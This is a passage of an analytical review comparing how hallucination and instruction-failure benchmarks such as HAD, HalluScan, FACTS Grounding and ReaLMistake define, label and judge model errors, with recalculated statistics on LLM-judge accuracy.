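For the test set, Xu and colleagues took 1,240 of the generated errors. Two annotators, both from the research team, independently checked whether each error matched the category that GPT-4o had been told to insert. The pass rate was 66.37%, and the annotators agreed 80.56% of the time. The team then edited the failed items where it could, which left 1,124 errors. Adding an equal number of error-free outputs brought the total to 2,248.

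A pass rate of 66.37% means that 823 items passed. If those went into the test set unchanged, the team must have rewritten the other 301 errors in the set, more than a quarter of the total.

The agreement is also weaker than it looks. If 66.37% is the share that both annotators accepted, Cohen's kappa is between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how the disagreements split. The annotators were also answering a yes-or-no question about one proposed category, and they would probably have agreed less if they had been choosing among all 11.

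### The outputs missing from the test

Clean examples are useful for training, but this procedure removes most of the outputs that make instruction failures and hallucinations hard to separate. GPT-4o was allowed to insert only one error, and the criteria required that the output contain no others. If the error was an unmet requirement, everything else had to agree with the input and with general knowledge, so a paragraph with the 1941 date could not have entered the test set.

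A single error that fits two categories was more likely to be included, but the team dropped or edited it if the annotators disagreed about it. A high score on the remaining examples is therefore weak evidence of how HAD would label the disputed cases.

Some ambiguous cases probably survived, because the annotators checked each error against only one category. Several of the paper's own examples are ambiguous. Asked to correct the grammar and spelling of "The dog barked loudley at it's foe," a model fixes both mistakes but adds a squirrel on a nearby branch. Xu and colleagues call this baseless information, but the squirrel also breaks the instruction, because the model was told only to correct the sentence. In another example, a user asks about "Imposter Syndrome" and the model describes "Imposters Syndrome". Xu and colleagues treat the extra "s" as a contradiction with the input, but it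 could just as well be a spelling mistake.

In such cases the official answer is whichever category GPT-4o was asked to insert.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real outputs often contain several errors of different types. They suggest splitting each output into smaller units before applying HAD. This would isolate the 1941 date, but it would not catch the missing bullets, because "exactly three bullet points" applies to the summary as a whole.

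### How well HAD names the error

HAD-14B correctly decided whether an output contained a hallucination 89.10% of the time, and gave the correct type 83.05% of the time. The difference looks small partly because half the test outputs are sound, and for those, seeing that there is no error answers both questions. The missing 6.05 points are 136 outputs, all of which contain errors. HAD therefore flagged about 12% of the faulty outputs for the wrong reason. (Judges of agent runs also find errors more easily than they classify them.)

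GPT-4o did much worse as a judge, at 63.08% and 40.30%, even though it had created the errors and its prompt included the definitions and two examples. Part of HAD's advantage probably comes from training on errors made by the same process as those in the test.

The scores vary widely by category.

| Category | Outputs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong task type | 40 | 49.30 | 87.50 | 63.06 |
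| Unmet requirement | 102 | 50.56 | 44.12 | 47.12 |
| Factual recall error | 66 | 41.18 | 31.82 | 35.90 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 69.23 | 16.67 | 26.87 |
| Structural incoherence | 197 | 93.89 | 85.79 | 89.66 |
| No hallucination | 1,124 | 86.76 | 86.30 | 86.53 |

The paper's confusion matrix, which counts how often outputs of each true category received each label, shows that HAD often labeled the two kinds of factual error "no hallucination". HAD also confused these two kinds with each other, and confused contradictions of the input with self-contradictions.

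Xu and colleagues blame the missed factual errors on a lack of background knowledge. Their test with retrieved Wikipedia passages supports this, as adding the passages raised F1 for factual inference errors from 26.87 to 52.17. But F1 for factual recall errors rose only from 35.90 to 37.84, which is odd, since a single wrong fact should be the easiest to check. The search query included the faulty output, so the wrong fact may have caused the search to retrieve the wrong passages.

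HAD is also weak on the instruction categories. The percentages imply that it labeled 160 outputs as one of the two instruction errors and had the exact category right for 80 of them. Some of the other 80 may be one instruction error mistaken for the other, but at least 39, about a quarter of the 160, had either a non-instruction error or no error.

These category scores don't match the headline results. They imply that HAD gave the correct type for 1,714 outputs, or 76.2%, and they account for only 2,084 labels on 2,248 outputs, possibly because the scoring software couldn't read 164 of HAD's replies. If 153 of those were correct, the total would be the headline 83.05%. The category scores could also come from a different run. Either way, HAD may be somewhat better at individual categories than the table suggests.

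Tests on other datasets are more informative about real outputs. HaluEval-general contains responses that a language model wrote to a wide range of requests. HAD-14B reached 79.94% accuracy there, slightly below GPT-4o's 81.30%. Xu and colleagues treat sound outputs as the positive class, so their "false negatives" are sound outputs that HAD wrongly flagged. They report that HAD labeled most of these as factual recall errors or unmet requirements.

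Some of those false alarms may not be mistakes. If a response ignores a word limit but states nothing false, HAD should flag it, while an annotator with a narrower definition of hallucination should pass it.

HAD-14B had a balanced accuracy of 51.85% on FaithBench, the set of summaries chosen because detectors disagreed about them. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on hallucinated and sound outputs, so guessing would give 50%. A version trained only to detect hallucinations, without naming the type, scored 57.74%.

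### HalluScan's formula cannot register a broken format

The "instruction hallucination" category in *HalluScan*, which Ahmed Cherif published in May 2026, covers wrong formats, ignored length limits, prohibited content and unanswered parts of a question. Cherif compares six methods of detecting hallucinations, one of which is an LLM judge. The judge splits a response into claims, decides whether each is supported and calculates:

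score = 1 − (supported claims ÷ all claims)

A higher score means more hallucination. Suppose the accurate paragraph about the bridge makes four claims: what the bridge connects, when work began, when it opened and who was chief engineer. All four are supported, so the score is 1 − 4/4 = 0, the best possible. Rewriting the paragraph as three bullets doesn't change the claims, so the score stays at 0. With the 1941 date, only three claims are supported, and the score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 in either format.

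The formula misses most other instruction failures. A summary ten times the permitted length scores 0 if every claim in it is supported. A response that answers only half the question can score 0, because the missing answers aren't claims. The reply that the capital of France is Paris can also score 0, even when it doesn't follow the instruction.

A judge can flag prohibited content only if it finds that content unsupported. Cherif's judge checks claims against general knowledge as well as the supplied context, so it might well accept the 1964 record. A judge could mark claims as unsupported because the format was wrong, but it would then be misapplying its criterion.

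The other five methods have the same limitation because they also work on claims or meanings. For example, one measures whether repeated responses make the same claims, so a model that writes a paragraph every time, whatever the user asked for, would look perfectly consistent.

The test data couldn't have exposed the problem. Cherif had four small models answer 50 questions from each of three question-answering datasets, for 600 responses in all. An automatic comparison with the stored answers labeled each response as hallucinated or not. Nothing in the data marks a broken instruction, and an answer that failed to match only because of its form would count as an ordinary hallucination.

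The judge also did badly at the task it was designed for. Its AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated response scores higher than a sound one, was 0.490, where 0.5 is chance. Cherif concluded that the scores ran backwards and reversed them, which gave 0.510, but neither figure is meaningfully different from chance. There were no human labels to check against. HalluScan therefore defines instruction hallucination but provides no evidence about how often it occurs or whether a judge can detect it.

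### Should a broken instruction count as hallucination?

The simplest argument for the broad definition is that a false summary and a summary in the wrong format both depart from what the user supplied. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this formally in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*. They define a set of acceptable responses for each query and count any response outside it as a hallucination, including a true one that ignores the instructions. This removes the need to decide where instruction failure ends and hallucination begins, but it makes "hallucination" a synonym for "error". They acknowledge that the definition even counts a response with the right meaning as a hallucination if its wording differs from every response in the set.

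*Beyond Facts* (2025), by Hao, Yu and You, offers a better argument. It breaks a request into constraints and defines "intent hallucination" as leaving out or misinterpreting one of them, whether or not the response is factually correct. The model then responds to a different request from the one the user made. In this sense, the model that answered the question about France made up the request. The argument works well for misread instructions but less well for forgotten ones, since a model that overlooks the words "three bullet points" hasn't invented anything.

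The main argument against the broad definition is that a single rate combines faults that need different fixes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) show that this problem arises even among factual errors. They define a hallucination as an incorrect answer given with confidence, so "I don't know" doesn't count. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again in different words and with different settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation.

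Among wrong answers from two models, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. Seven existing uncertainty-based methods corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. A team that knew only its total hallucination rate couldn't tell which kind of error it had, and counting broken formats, which need a different fix, would make the total even less useful.

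Kim and colleagues also examined how 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles define the word. Of these, 40% used it to mean any factual error, 35% a confident error, 21% content unfaithful to a source and 4% a logical inconsistency. None of the four categories is specific to instruction failure, though some of the papers in the "unfaithful" group may include it.

Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than Huang and colleagues, but their definition doesn't settle whether a broken instruction counts as one. They object that Huang and colleagues' survey counts factual errors that match a model's training data, but they don't object to its instruction category. Their own "intrinsic hallucination" covers content that contradicts the user's input, and one of their examples is also an instruction failure. In it, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the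 user asks where they took place "according to the doc". The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document and disregards the instruction to rely on it.

The narrower definition is better for any evaluation that reports a single rate. If the evaluator publishes each category separately, the definition matters much less, because readers can leave out the instruction categories and add up the rest. They can do this with HAD's output but not with HalluScan's single score. But the new total depends on accurate category labels, and HAD puts many of its instruction labels on outputs with other errors, so leaving those out would remove some real hallucinations from the count.

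## FACTS Grounding: checking the request first and the facts second

HAD gives one judge a single list that includes both broken instructions and ungrounded content. Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding instead checks separately whether the response sufficiently addresses the request and whether the supplied document supports every claim in it.

The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, of which 859 are private so that developers can't tune their models to the whole set. Each prompt combines a document, a user request that the document can answer, and a system instruction to rely only on the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 20,000 words according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), but the average is under a tenth of that. About half the documents are medical or legal, and most requests ask the model to find facts or summarize. To keep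 the focus on grounding, Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that need creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge, because these would also test other abilities.

In version 1, three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) perform both checks. A response passes the grounding check only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so one invented detail fails the whole response. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses that pass, and the benchmark averages the three scores.

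### Why grounding needs a gate

This all-or-nothing rule favors responses that make few claims. In one of the paper's examples, a user supplies a company's annual financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this reply, but the reply gives no reasons. It would score higher on grounding alone than an answer with four correct reasons and one wrong one.

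The gate is meant to remove such replies. Its prompt tells the judge to list the instructions in the request, including any implied by the type of task, and rank them by importance. The judge then checks both the response and a "baseline" response, supplied for calibration, against each instruction. The paper doesn't explain where the baseline comes from. The verdict is "No Issues", "Minor Issue(s)" or "Major Issue(s)", and only major issues count toward disqualification.

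Jacovi and colleagues tested the gate judges with the full prompt, including the document, and with only the user's request. All three judges had a higher macro-F1 with only the request, so the researchers adopted that version. If "user request only" is meant literally, it leaves out the system instruction as well as the document, which changes what the gate can detect.

Some of the benchmark's formatting rules are in the system instruction. In the example that requires exactly three bullet points per section, the user just asks "which famous economists are mentioned?" A gate judge that receives only this question can't check for the bullet points. The gate therefore tests whether a response answers the question, which is much narrower than testing instruction-following in general.

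Leaving the system instruction out of the gate judge's prompt also helps keep the two checks separate. Every system instruction restricts the model to the document, so any response that adds outside knowledge breaks an instruction. A judge shown that rule could disqualify a response for the same fault that the grounding check is supposed to catch. Without the rule, the bridge summary with the 1964 record can pass the gate and fail on grounding. Jacovi and colleagues chose the shorter prompt for its macro-F1 and don't mention this benefit.

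### Disqualified means inaccurate

Because a disqualified response counts as inaccurate, the final "factuality score" is the percentage of responses that pass both checks.

Jacovi and colleagues published the version 1 scores before and after disqualification, so readers can partly separate the two kinds of failure. The middle column below shows the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Passed both checks | Grounded but disqualified | Ungrounded |
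|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 83.6 | 2.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.9 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4 | 2.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 1.0 | 20.2 |
| o1-preview | 61.7 | 0.4 | 37.9 |

Responses with both faults fall in the last column because the grounding judges had failed them before disqualification. They therefore count toward the hallucination figure but not the instruction-failure figure. Continual-NExT does the reverse, counting outputs with both faults as instruction failures.

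Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualification lowers scores by 1 to 5 points. In their averaged scores, the drop ranges from 0.4 to 2.9 points, but it varies more in individual judges' scores. On the private prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 6.4 points with Gemini as judge, 6.0 with GPT-4o and only 1.2 with Claude. On the public prompts, all three drops were about 1 point. Perhaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more refusals or failed outputs on the private prompts, and the Gemini and GPT-4o judges considered them grounded while the Claude judge did not.

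Disqualifying responses that failed the instruction check also swapped the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental by 0.2 points before disqualification and trailed it by 0.7 afterward, so the published winner on "factuality" depended on the instruction check. Both gaps are well within the reported margins of error of nearly 2 points either way, so the swap isn't good evidence about which model is better.

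### The gate judges miss most bad responses

Jacovi and colleagues checked the grounding judges against human labels on 402 responses and the gate judges on another 450. These are the results for the prompts they chose.

| Check | Judge | Macro-F1 | Bad responses missed | Sound responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 45% | 11% |
| Grounding | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 56% | 5% |
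| Grounding | GPT-4o | 69.7 | 32% | 17% |
| Addresses the request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.9 | 63% | 16% |
| Addresses the request | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.3 | 74% | 12% |
| Addresses the request | GPT-4o | 55.2 | 81% | 5% |

The three grounding judges have nearly the same macro-F1 but make different mistakes. Gemini accepts more than half of the ungrounded responses, while GPT-4o rejects more than three times as many grounded ones as Gemini does. Gemini is also more lenient on the leaderboard, where o1-preview scored 69.2 on the public prompts with Gemini as judge and 50.1 with GPT-4o. Averaging the judges' scores makes the ranking less dependent on any one judge, but the absolute score still depends on which judges are used.

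The gate judges are considerably worse. Their percentages fit a test set of 150 responses that people called ineligible and 300 that people called eligible. A judge that approved everything would be right 66.7% of the time on such a set, and the three chosen judges were right 67% to 70% of the time. (The paper doesn't specify which class is positive in this table. The other reading would have the judges rejecting most of the good responses, which is hard to square with such a small drop in scores.)

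### Why unanimity makes the gate more lenient

The panel disqualifies a response only if all three judges find a major issue. GPT-4o caught 29 of the 150 ineligible responses, so the panel could have caught at most 29 (19%). If the judges' catches were statistically independent, the panel would have caught about three (2%).

The real figure probably lies between the two, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of high-accuracy frontier judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Unanimous catches are therefore more likely than independence implies, but a unanimous verdict is also less reassuring, since three judges can share one mistake.

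Jacovi and colleagues explain that the unanimity rule keeps the benchmark focused on grounding while still filtering out the worst responses. The rule is reasonable given how weak the judges are. Under it, the panel could wrongly reject at most 16 of the 300 eligible responses. If one objection were enough, the panel would wrongly reject at least 49, and each would count as inaccurate even if every claim in it was grounded. Because the rule is so lenient, the drop in scores is a poor measure of how often models fail to answer the question.

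Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, recommend nearly the opposite rule. They had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected raised that to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, so another task would need its own labels.

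Whether to require unanimity depends on what the score is for. They wanted to estimate how often feedback was valid, so missed errors directly biased the result. For FACTS, the gate is secondary. But a team using the FACTS gate to measure instruction failures should not require unanimity, and should report how many responses each judge rejected.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of frontier models, still uses the lenient rule. It runs the benchmark's 860 public prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, and a response passes the gate if any one of them approves it.

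### Version 2 changed the judges but not the prompts they grade

*The FACTS Leaderboard* introduced version 2 in December 2025. Version 2 keeps the 1,719 prompts but replaces the three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It also changes the grounding prompt slightly, though the paper does not print the new wording.

The new judges reached macro-F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2 on 320 human-labeled responses. These scores are lower than those for version 1, but version 1 was tested on a different set. The three old models, with the old prompt, scored 53 to 60 on the new set, so the new judges appear to be better.

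They are also stricter. The percentages imply that people found 68 of the 320 responses ungrounded. With the old prompt, GPT-5 flagged 37 responses, of which 19 were ungrounded and 18 were sound. With the new prompt, it flagged 115, of which 46 were ungrounded and 69 were sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 with the new prompt, 33 of them correctly. Averaged over the two judges, the new prompt would mark 30% of these responses as ungrounded, while people marked 21%. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for this bias, but the leaderboard reports uncorrected scores.

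The paper gives no new validation for the gate. The same two models judge whether a response is eligible, but the paper doesn't specify whether both must agree to disqualify one. It also omits the scores before disqualification. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 on version 2, but readers can't tell how many of its other responses contained ungrounded claims and how many failed to answer the request.

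The smaller panel also changes who might benefit from self-preference. In version 1, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, and all nine models tested came from companies with a judge on the panel. Version 2 ranks models from Anthropic and xAI but has no judge from either. If the new judges favor their own companies' models by about 3 points, averaging two judges would raise those models' scores by about 1.6 points. That could reorder close competitors, but it is too small to explain the 7.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

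FACTS Multimodal, another part of the same paper, reports its two checks more usefully. It applies both to each written answer to a question about an image. The "coverage" check tests whether the answer includes the facts that people marked as essential, and the "no-contradiction" check tests whether it avoids contradicting those facts, the image or common knowledge. An answer must pass both to count as accurate. When validated against human labels, the checks had macro-F1 scores of 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions.

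The paper publishes both pass rates along with the combined score, so subtraction gives the overlap.

| Model | Passed both | Missing facts only | Contradiction only | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 11.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 19.5 |

The two models' combined scores are close, but Gemini 3 Pro more often contradicts something and GPT-5 more often leaves something out. The two kinds of failure overlap heavily, partly because a wrong answer usually both omits the essential fact and contradicts it. In one example, the user asks for the genus of a butterfly and the model names the wrong one. Coverage therefore doesn't measure instruction-following alone, since a model can address the question directly and still fail on coverage.

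### Steady verdicts with unsteady reasons

FACTS validated its judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels. This comparison does not test whether a judge would give the same verdict if it graded the same response again.

Shergadwala (2026) tested this for instruction-following in *The Stability Trap*. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees, 320 texts in total. The same four models then each judged every text 90 times, with the randomness setting at zero, for a total of 115,200 judgments. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about objective requirements, such as a 200-word limit, and subjective ones, such as a constructive tone.

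Average agreement between repeated verdicts exceeded 99% for both types and was slightly higher for subjective verdicts than for objective ones. The main exception was the smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, whose agreement fell to 88.6% on a question that combined several requirements.

The explanations varied much more. Shergadwala extracted the core of each one (a number, a quotation or an assertion), grouped those that matched and measured the share in the largest group. For the word limit on performance reviews, that share was 19%, because the judges reported different word counts. The share was above 90% when the judges had to find specific items, such as skills from a list, and between 35% and 83% for subjective requirements.

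Different explanations aren't always a problem. Two runs can cite different verbs as evidence that a statement is "action-oriented", and both can be right. But a text has only one correct word count under a given counting rule. Counts of 185 and 192 lead to the same verdict under a 200-word limit, but an error of that size could change the verdict for a 198-word text. Shergadwala recommends using code to check anything that code can check.

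The study has no human labels, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A judge could miss the same violation 90 times out of 90. Running the FACTS gate judges repeatedly might therefore make their verdicts look reliable without catching more bad responses.

### Asking about each error separately

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of judges on both kinds of error. It compares five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary generative model from OpenAI, on 9,852 test items. Decision models choose from a fixed set of verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing an explanation.

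The study uses the survey taxonomy that counts instruction failure as a kind of hallucination, but it uses a separate yes-or-no question for each of five error types.

The prompts also separate the two kinds of failure explicitly. The grounding prompt instructs the judge to ignore violations of format, length and other instructions, and to pass a response that declines to answer. The instruction prompt instructs it to ignore factual and contextual errors unless they directly violate an explicit instruction. The accurate paragraph about the bridge would fail only the instruction check, and the bullets with the 1941 date would fail only the grounding check. The 1964 record could still fail both, because adding it directly violates the user's explicit instruction to use only the document. As in FACTS, the grounding check would pass a vague reply, so the instruction check is still needed.

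The labels for ungrounded content come from RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied sources. The labels for instruction failures come from *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which used human annotators, and scripts where available, to check each response against a list of constraints. Detecting violations was the judges' main weakness in that benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, had an F1 of 0.91 for satisfied constraints and 0.68 for violated ones. People scored 0.74 on violated constraints, so the task is fairly hard even for them.

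Here are the results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Ungrounded content: balanced accuracy | Missed / false alarms | Instruction failure: balanced accuracy | Missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7 | 6% / 29% | 78.9 | 14% / 28% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 82.7 | 31% / 3% | 71.1 | 41% / 17% |
| Jev | 82.5 | 21% / 14% | 61.8 | 20% / 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0 | 2% / 70% | 54.2 | 3% / 89% |

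GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's model are tied on ungrounded content but would give very different estimates of how common it is. If 15% of a model's responses were ungrounded, then at these error rates GPT-6 Sol would flag about 39% of all responses and Perplexity's model about 13%. Perplexity's model comes much closer, but only because its missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel at that rate. If half the responses were ungrounded, it would flag only about 36%.

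All four judges find instruction failures harder to detect than ungrounded content, and the cheap judges fall furthest behind. Running the whole test cost $0.21 with Perplexity's model and $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol. For ungrounded content, passing the cases Perplexity's model was least confident about to another decision model raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, above GPT-6 Sol. For instruction failures, the best such combination was 7.1 points behind GPT-6 Sol. A team could save money by using decision models for the grounding check and a generative model only for the instruction check, after testing both on its own data.

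GPT-6 Sol missed 14% of instruction failures, while the FACTS gate judges missed 63% to 81%. Judges have surely improved since 2024, but the standards for failure also differ. Liu, Xue and colleagues count any violated constraint as a failure, while the FACTS gate judges look for major problems. Responses with several violations are also easier to catch. Perplexity's model caught 46% of responses that broke one constraint and 74% of those that broke three or more. GPT-6 Sol caught 76% of responses that broke one constraint.

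The study uses a separate dataset for each kind of error, so no response has human labels for both grounding and instruction-following. The results therefore can't show whether judges distinguish the two faults when a response has both, or whether an invented fact makes a judge more likely to also report a broken instruction.

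## ReaLMistake: several labels for one response

An evaluator who wants to count responses with two kinds of error needs people to check each response for both. Kamoi and colleagues had people do this in 2024 for their benchmark, ReaLMistake, which contains 900 responses to three kinds of task, 420 from GPT-4 and 480 from Llama 2 70B. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labeling them.

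The annotators marked each response as sound or faulty. They gave each faulty response every label that applied from a set of four: reasoning error, instruction-following failure, unfaithfulness to the supplied context, and error in "parameterized knowledge" (facts the model stored during training). The last two correspond to ungrounded content and factual error.

Both models are long out of date, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. But the labels still show how much a precedence rule can change a breakdown of errors.

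### Building tasks around the labels

Kamoi and colleagues chose the four criteria before designing the tasks, so that annotators would rarely have to make subjective judgments. They ruled out summarization, for example, because people disagree about which parts of a document a summary should include.

- **Math problems.** The model writes a word problem and its solution. It must meet two to four requirements, such as including a particular number or using a linear equation.
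- **Fact-checking.** The model checks every piece of information in a claim from Wikipedia against supplied evidence.
- **Answerability.** The model answers a factual question, or calls it unanswerable if it contains a false detail or requires knowledge from after a stated date.

The annotators practiced for about two weeks. One person then labeled each response and another verified it. The team removed the 3.8% of cases that were too ambiguous or had other faults such as bad grammar. On a sample of the rest, three annotators had an average F1 of 95.7 for judging whether a response contained an error. This test did not cover which labels a response should get.

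Annotators have more room to disagree about the labels. Suppose a user asks who was chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge, "which opened in 1941", and the model replies "Joseph Strauss". The answer is right, but the model doesn't point out that the date is wrong. One annotation rule counts failing to point out a mistake in the question as a knowledge error. Another counts it as an instruction failure if the response contains no factual or reasoning mistakes of its own. The reply fits both rules, so annotators could easily have given it different labels.

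### What a precedence rule would hide

The overlap can be calculated for the math problems because only two of the labels apply to them. The share of responses with both faults is the share with reasoning errors, plus the share with instruction failures, minus the share with any error. For GPT-4, that is 25.0 + 57.1 − 62.1 = 20.0%.

The last two rows below show what would remain of each category under a precedence rule.

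| Share of responses | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 25.0% | 51.2% |
| Instruction failure | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Any error | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Both errors | 20.0% | 38.8% |
| Reasoning errors, if instruction failure wins | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Instruction failures, if reasoning error wins | 37.1% | 28.8% |

GPT-4 made reasoning errors in 35 responses, and 28 of those responses also broke an instruction. Under a rule like Continual-NExT's, only the other 7 would count as reasoning errors, and a reader might conclude that GPT-4 rarely made them on this task.

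For Llama 2, which error appears more common depends on the rule for choosing one label when a response has several. Instruction failures outnumber reasoning errors by more than five to one if instruction failure takes precedence, but reasoning errors are nearly twice as common as instruction failures if reasoning error does.

The rule can reverse a comparison between the two models. Llama 2 broke instructions more often than GPT-4 (67.5% against 57.1%). But if reasoning error takes priority, Llama 2 appears to break them less often (28.8% against 37.1%), because its many reasoning errors hide more of its instruction failures.

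Some of this overlap comes from the annotation rules. The prompt requires a valid, answerable problem, so a problem with no answer counts as an instruction failure. The solution to such a problem will probably also contain a reasoning error, in which case one flaw gets two labels. But both faults are so common that much of the overlap would exist even if they were unrelated. About 14% of GPT-4's responses and 35% of Llama 2's would have both by chance alone.

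This also means that the overlap should shrink as models improve. If each fault occurred in 10% of responses and the two faults were unrelated, only 1% of responses would have both, and the precedence rule would hardly matter. The figures describe instruction failures and reasoning errors, so instruction failures and hallucinations might overlap more or less.

### How the 2024 detectors compared with people

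Kamoi and colleagues also tested 12 language models as error detectors. They asked the models only whether a response contained an error, so the results don't show whether a judge could have assigned the four labels. The table gives recall on GPT-4's responses for three of the detectors and for people.

| Detector | Math problems | Fact-checking | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 59.5% | 11.9% | 12.6% |
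| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% | 38.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| People | 81.8% | 95.5% | 86.4% |

Llama 2 flagged almost everything, which is the only reason it seems to come close to human performance. Its accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 84% of the error-free fact-checking responses. At least 88% of the responses GPT-4 flagged were faulty, but it missed most of the errors outside the math task.

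The detectors' explanations were also unreliable. In a manual check, the open-source models often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better but still made mistakes, especially on the math problems. A judge that names the wrong fault could still get full credit in a yes-or-no test, even though it would put the response in the wrong category.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on average. Listing the "error" option first raised recall by 16% with one wording and 27% with another. Asking the detector to find errors, rather than to evaluate whether the response was valid, raised recall by 17%. The strongest models were much less sensitive to these changes, so their recall stayed low.

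Majority voting didn't help either. Kamoi and colleagues combined 12 verdicts on each response by running three open-source models with four prompts each. On GPT-4's math problems, the vote caught 25.3% of the errors, while the three models averaged 75.3%, 35.1% and 23.3% on their own. Two of the three usually missed errors, so they could outvote the one that flagged them. Combining five verdicts sampled from the same detector gave no consistent improvement.

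These detectors date from 2023 and early 2024, and current judges such as GPT-6 Sol probably miss far fewer errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) tests judges on harder material, the long reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Choosing the most relevant error

Later schemes have many more categories, but not all of them allow several labels for one response. *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has 15 categories in six groups, but annotators and judges choose only the most relevant one for each faulty response. There is no precedence rule, so they have to decide case by case which of two faults matters more. Xu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for errors that occur together.

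ReaLMistake's "hallucination" category covers content that conflicts with real-world facts or the user's input. Its "instruction following" category covers failures of content, format and length, but some failures to do what the user asked are in a separate category called "response quality". For example, two replies that each give only part of what the user requested get different labels. When a user asks for ten Chinese books and gets four, the error is an instruction failure. When a user asks for Tolstoy's birth and death dates and gets only his birth date, the error is a "missing answer", under response quality.

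A judge can easily confuse such categories. When a model was asked for a password and gave advice on creating one, GPT-4 labeled the reply a missing answer. Xu, Xie and colleagues treat this as a mistake because they labeled it content inconsistency. But the user didn't get a password, so GPT-4's label seems reasonable too.

(The English version of the judge's prompt makes matters worse by defining "format inconsistency" as a failure to meet *content* standards. The Chinese version has the right definition, and most of the data is in Chinese.)

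Three annotators labeled each of the 21,702 responses. They agreed closely on the error category. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.83. Xu, Xie and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge, MisAttributionLLM, on most of this data and tested it on the rest.

| Judge | F1 for detecting an error | Accuracy in naming its category |
|---|---|---|
| MisAttributionLLM | 0.970 | 83.6% |
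| GPT-4 | 0.885 | 72.4% |

The test set seems to contain 2,896 responses, of which 949 are faulty. It is unclear whether the accuracy figures include the sound responses, for which the correct category is "none". If they do, MisAttributionLLM named the right category for about half of the faulty responses and GPT-4 for about 37%, much lower than the accuracies in the table.

The results also give little evidence of how well judges identify instruction failures, which make up only 9% of the errors in the full dataset, compared with 60% for reasoning errors. Xu, Xie and colleagues report accuracy and micro-F1, which give every response equal weight, but no scores by category. A judge could get most instruction failures wrong with little effect on either score.

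### Including every error that might apply

*COCOABENCH* (2026) takes the opposite approach. The benchmark has 153 tasks in which AI agents browse websites, run code and interpret images to reach an answer. When a run fails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigns it one or more of nine error codes. The prompt tells the judge to include a code even if the failure only partly matches it, and to "err on the side of inclusion."

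Across six models, reasoning and planning errors made up 54% of the codes, visual errors 29% and tool errors 17%. These are shares of all the codes assigned, not of runs, so a run with four codes counts four times.

Shares of codes can also be misleading when comparing models. Visual errors made up a smaller share of the codes for Kimi K2.5 (30%) than for GPT-5.4 (32%), but Kimi failed 137 runs and GPT-5.4 failed 96. If both models received the same number of codes per failed run, Kimi had about a third more visual errors.

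Instruction failures and hallucinations each fall under more than one code. The "format error" code covers leaving out required tags or answering only part of the question, while "incorrect reasoning" covers an agent solving an easier problem than the one assigned. Invented tool results have their own code, but invented values for a chart the agent never looked at count as "missing visual perception".

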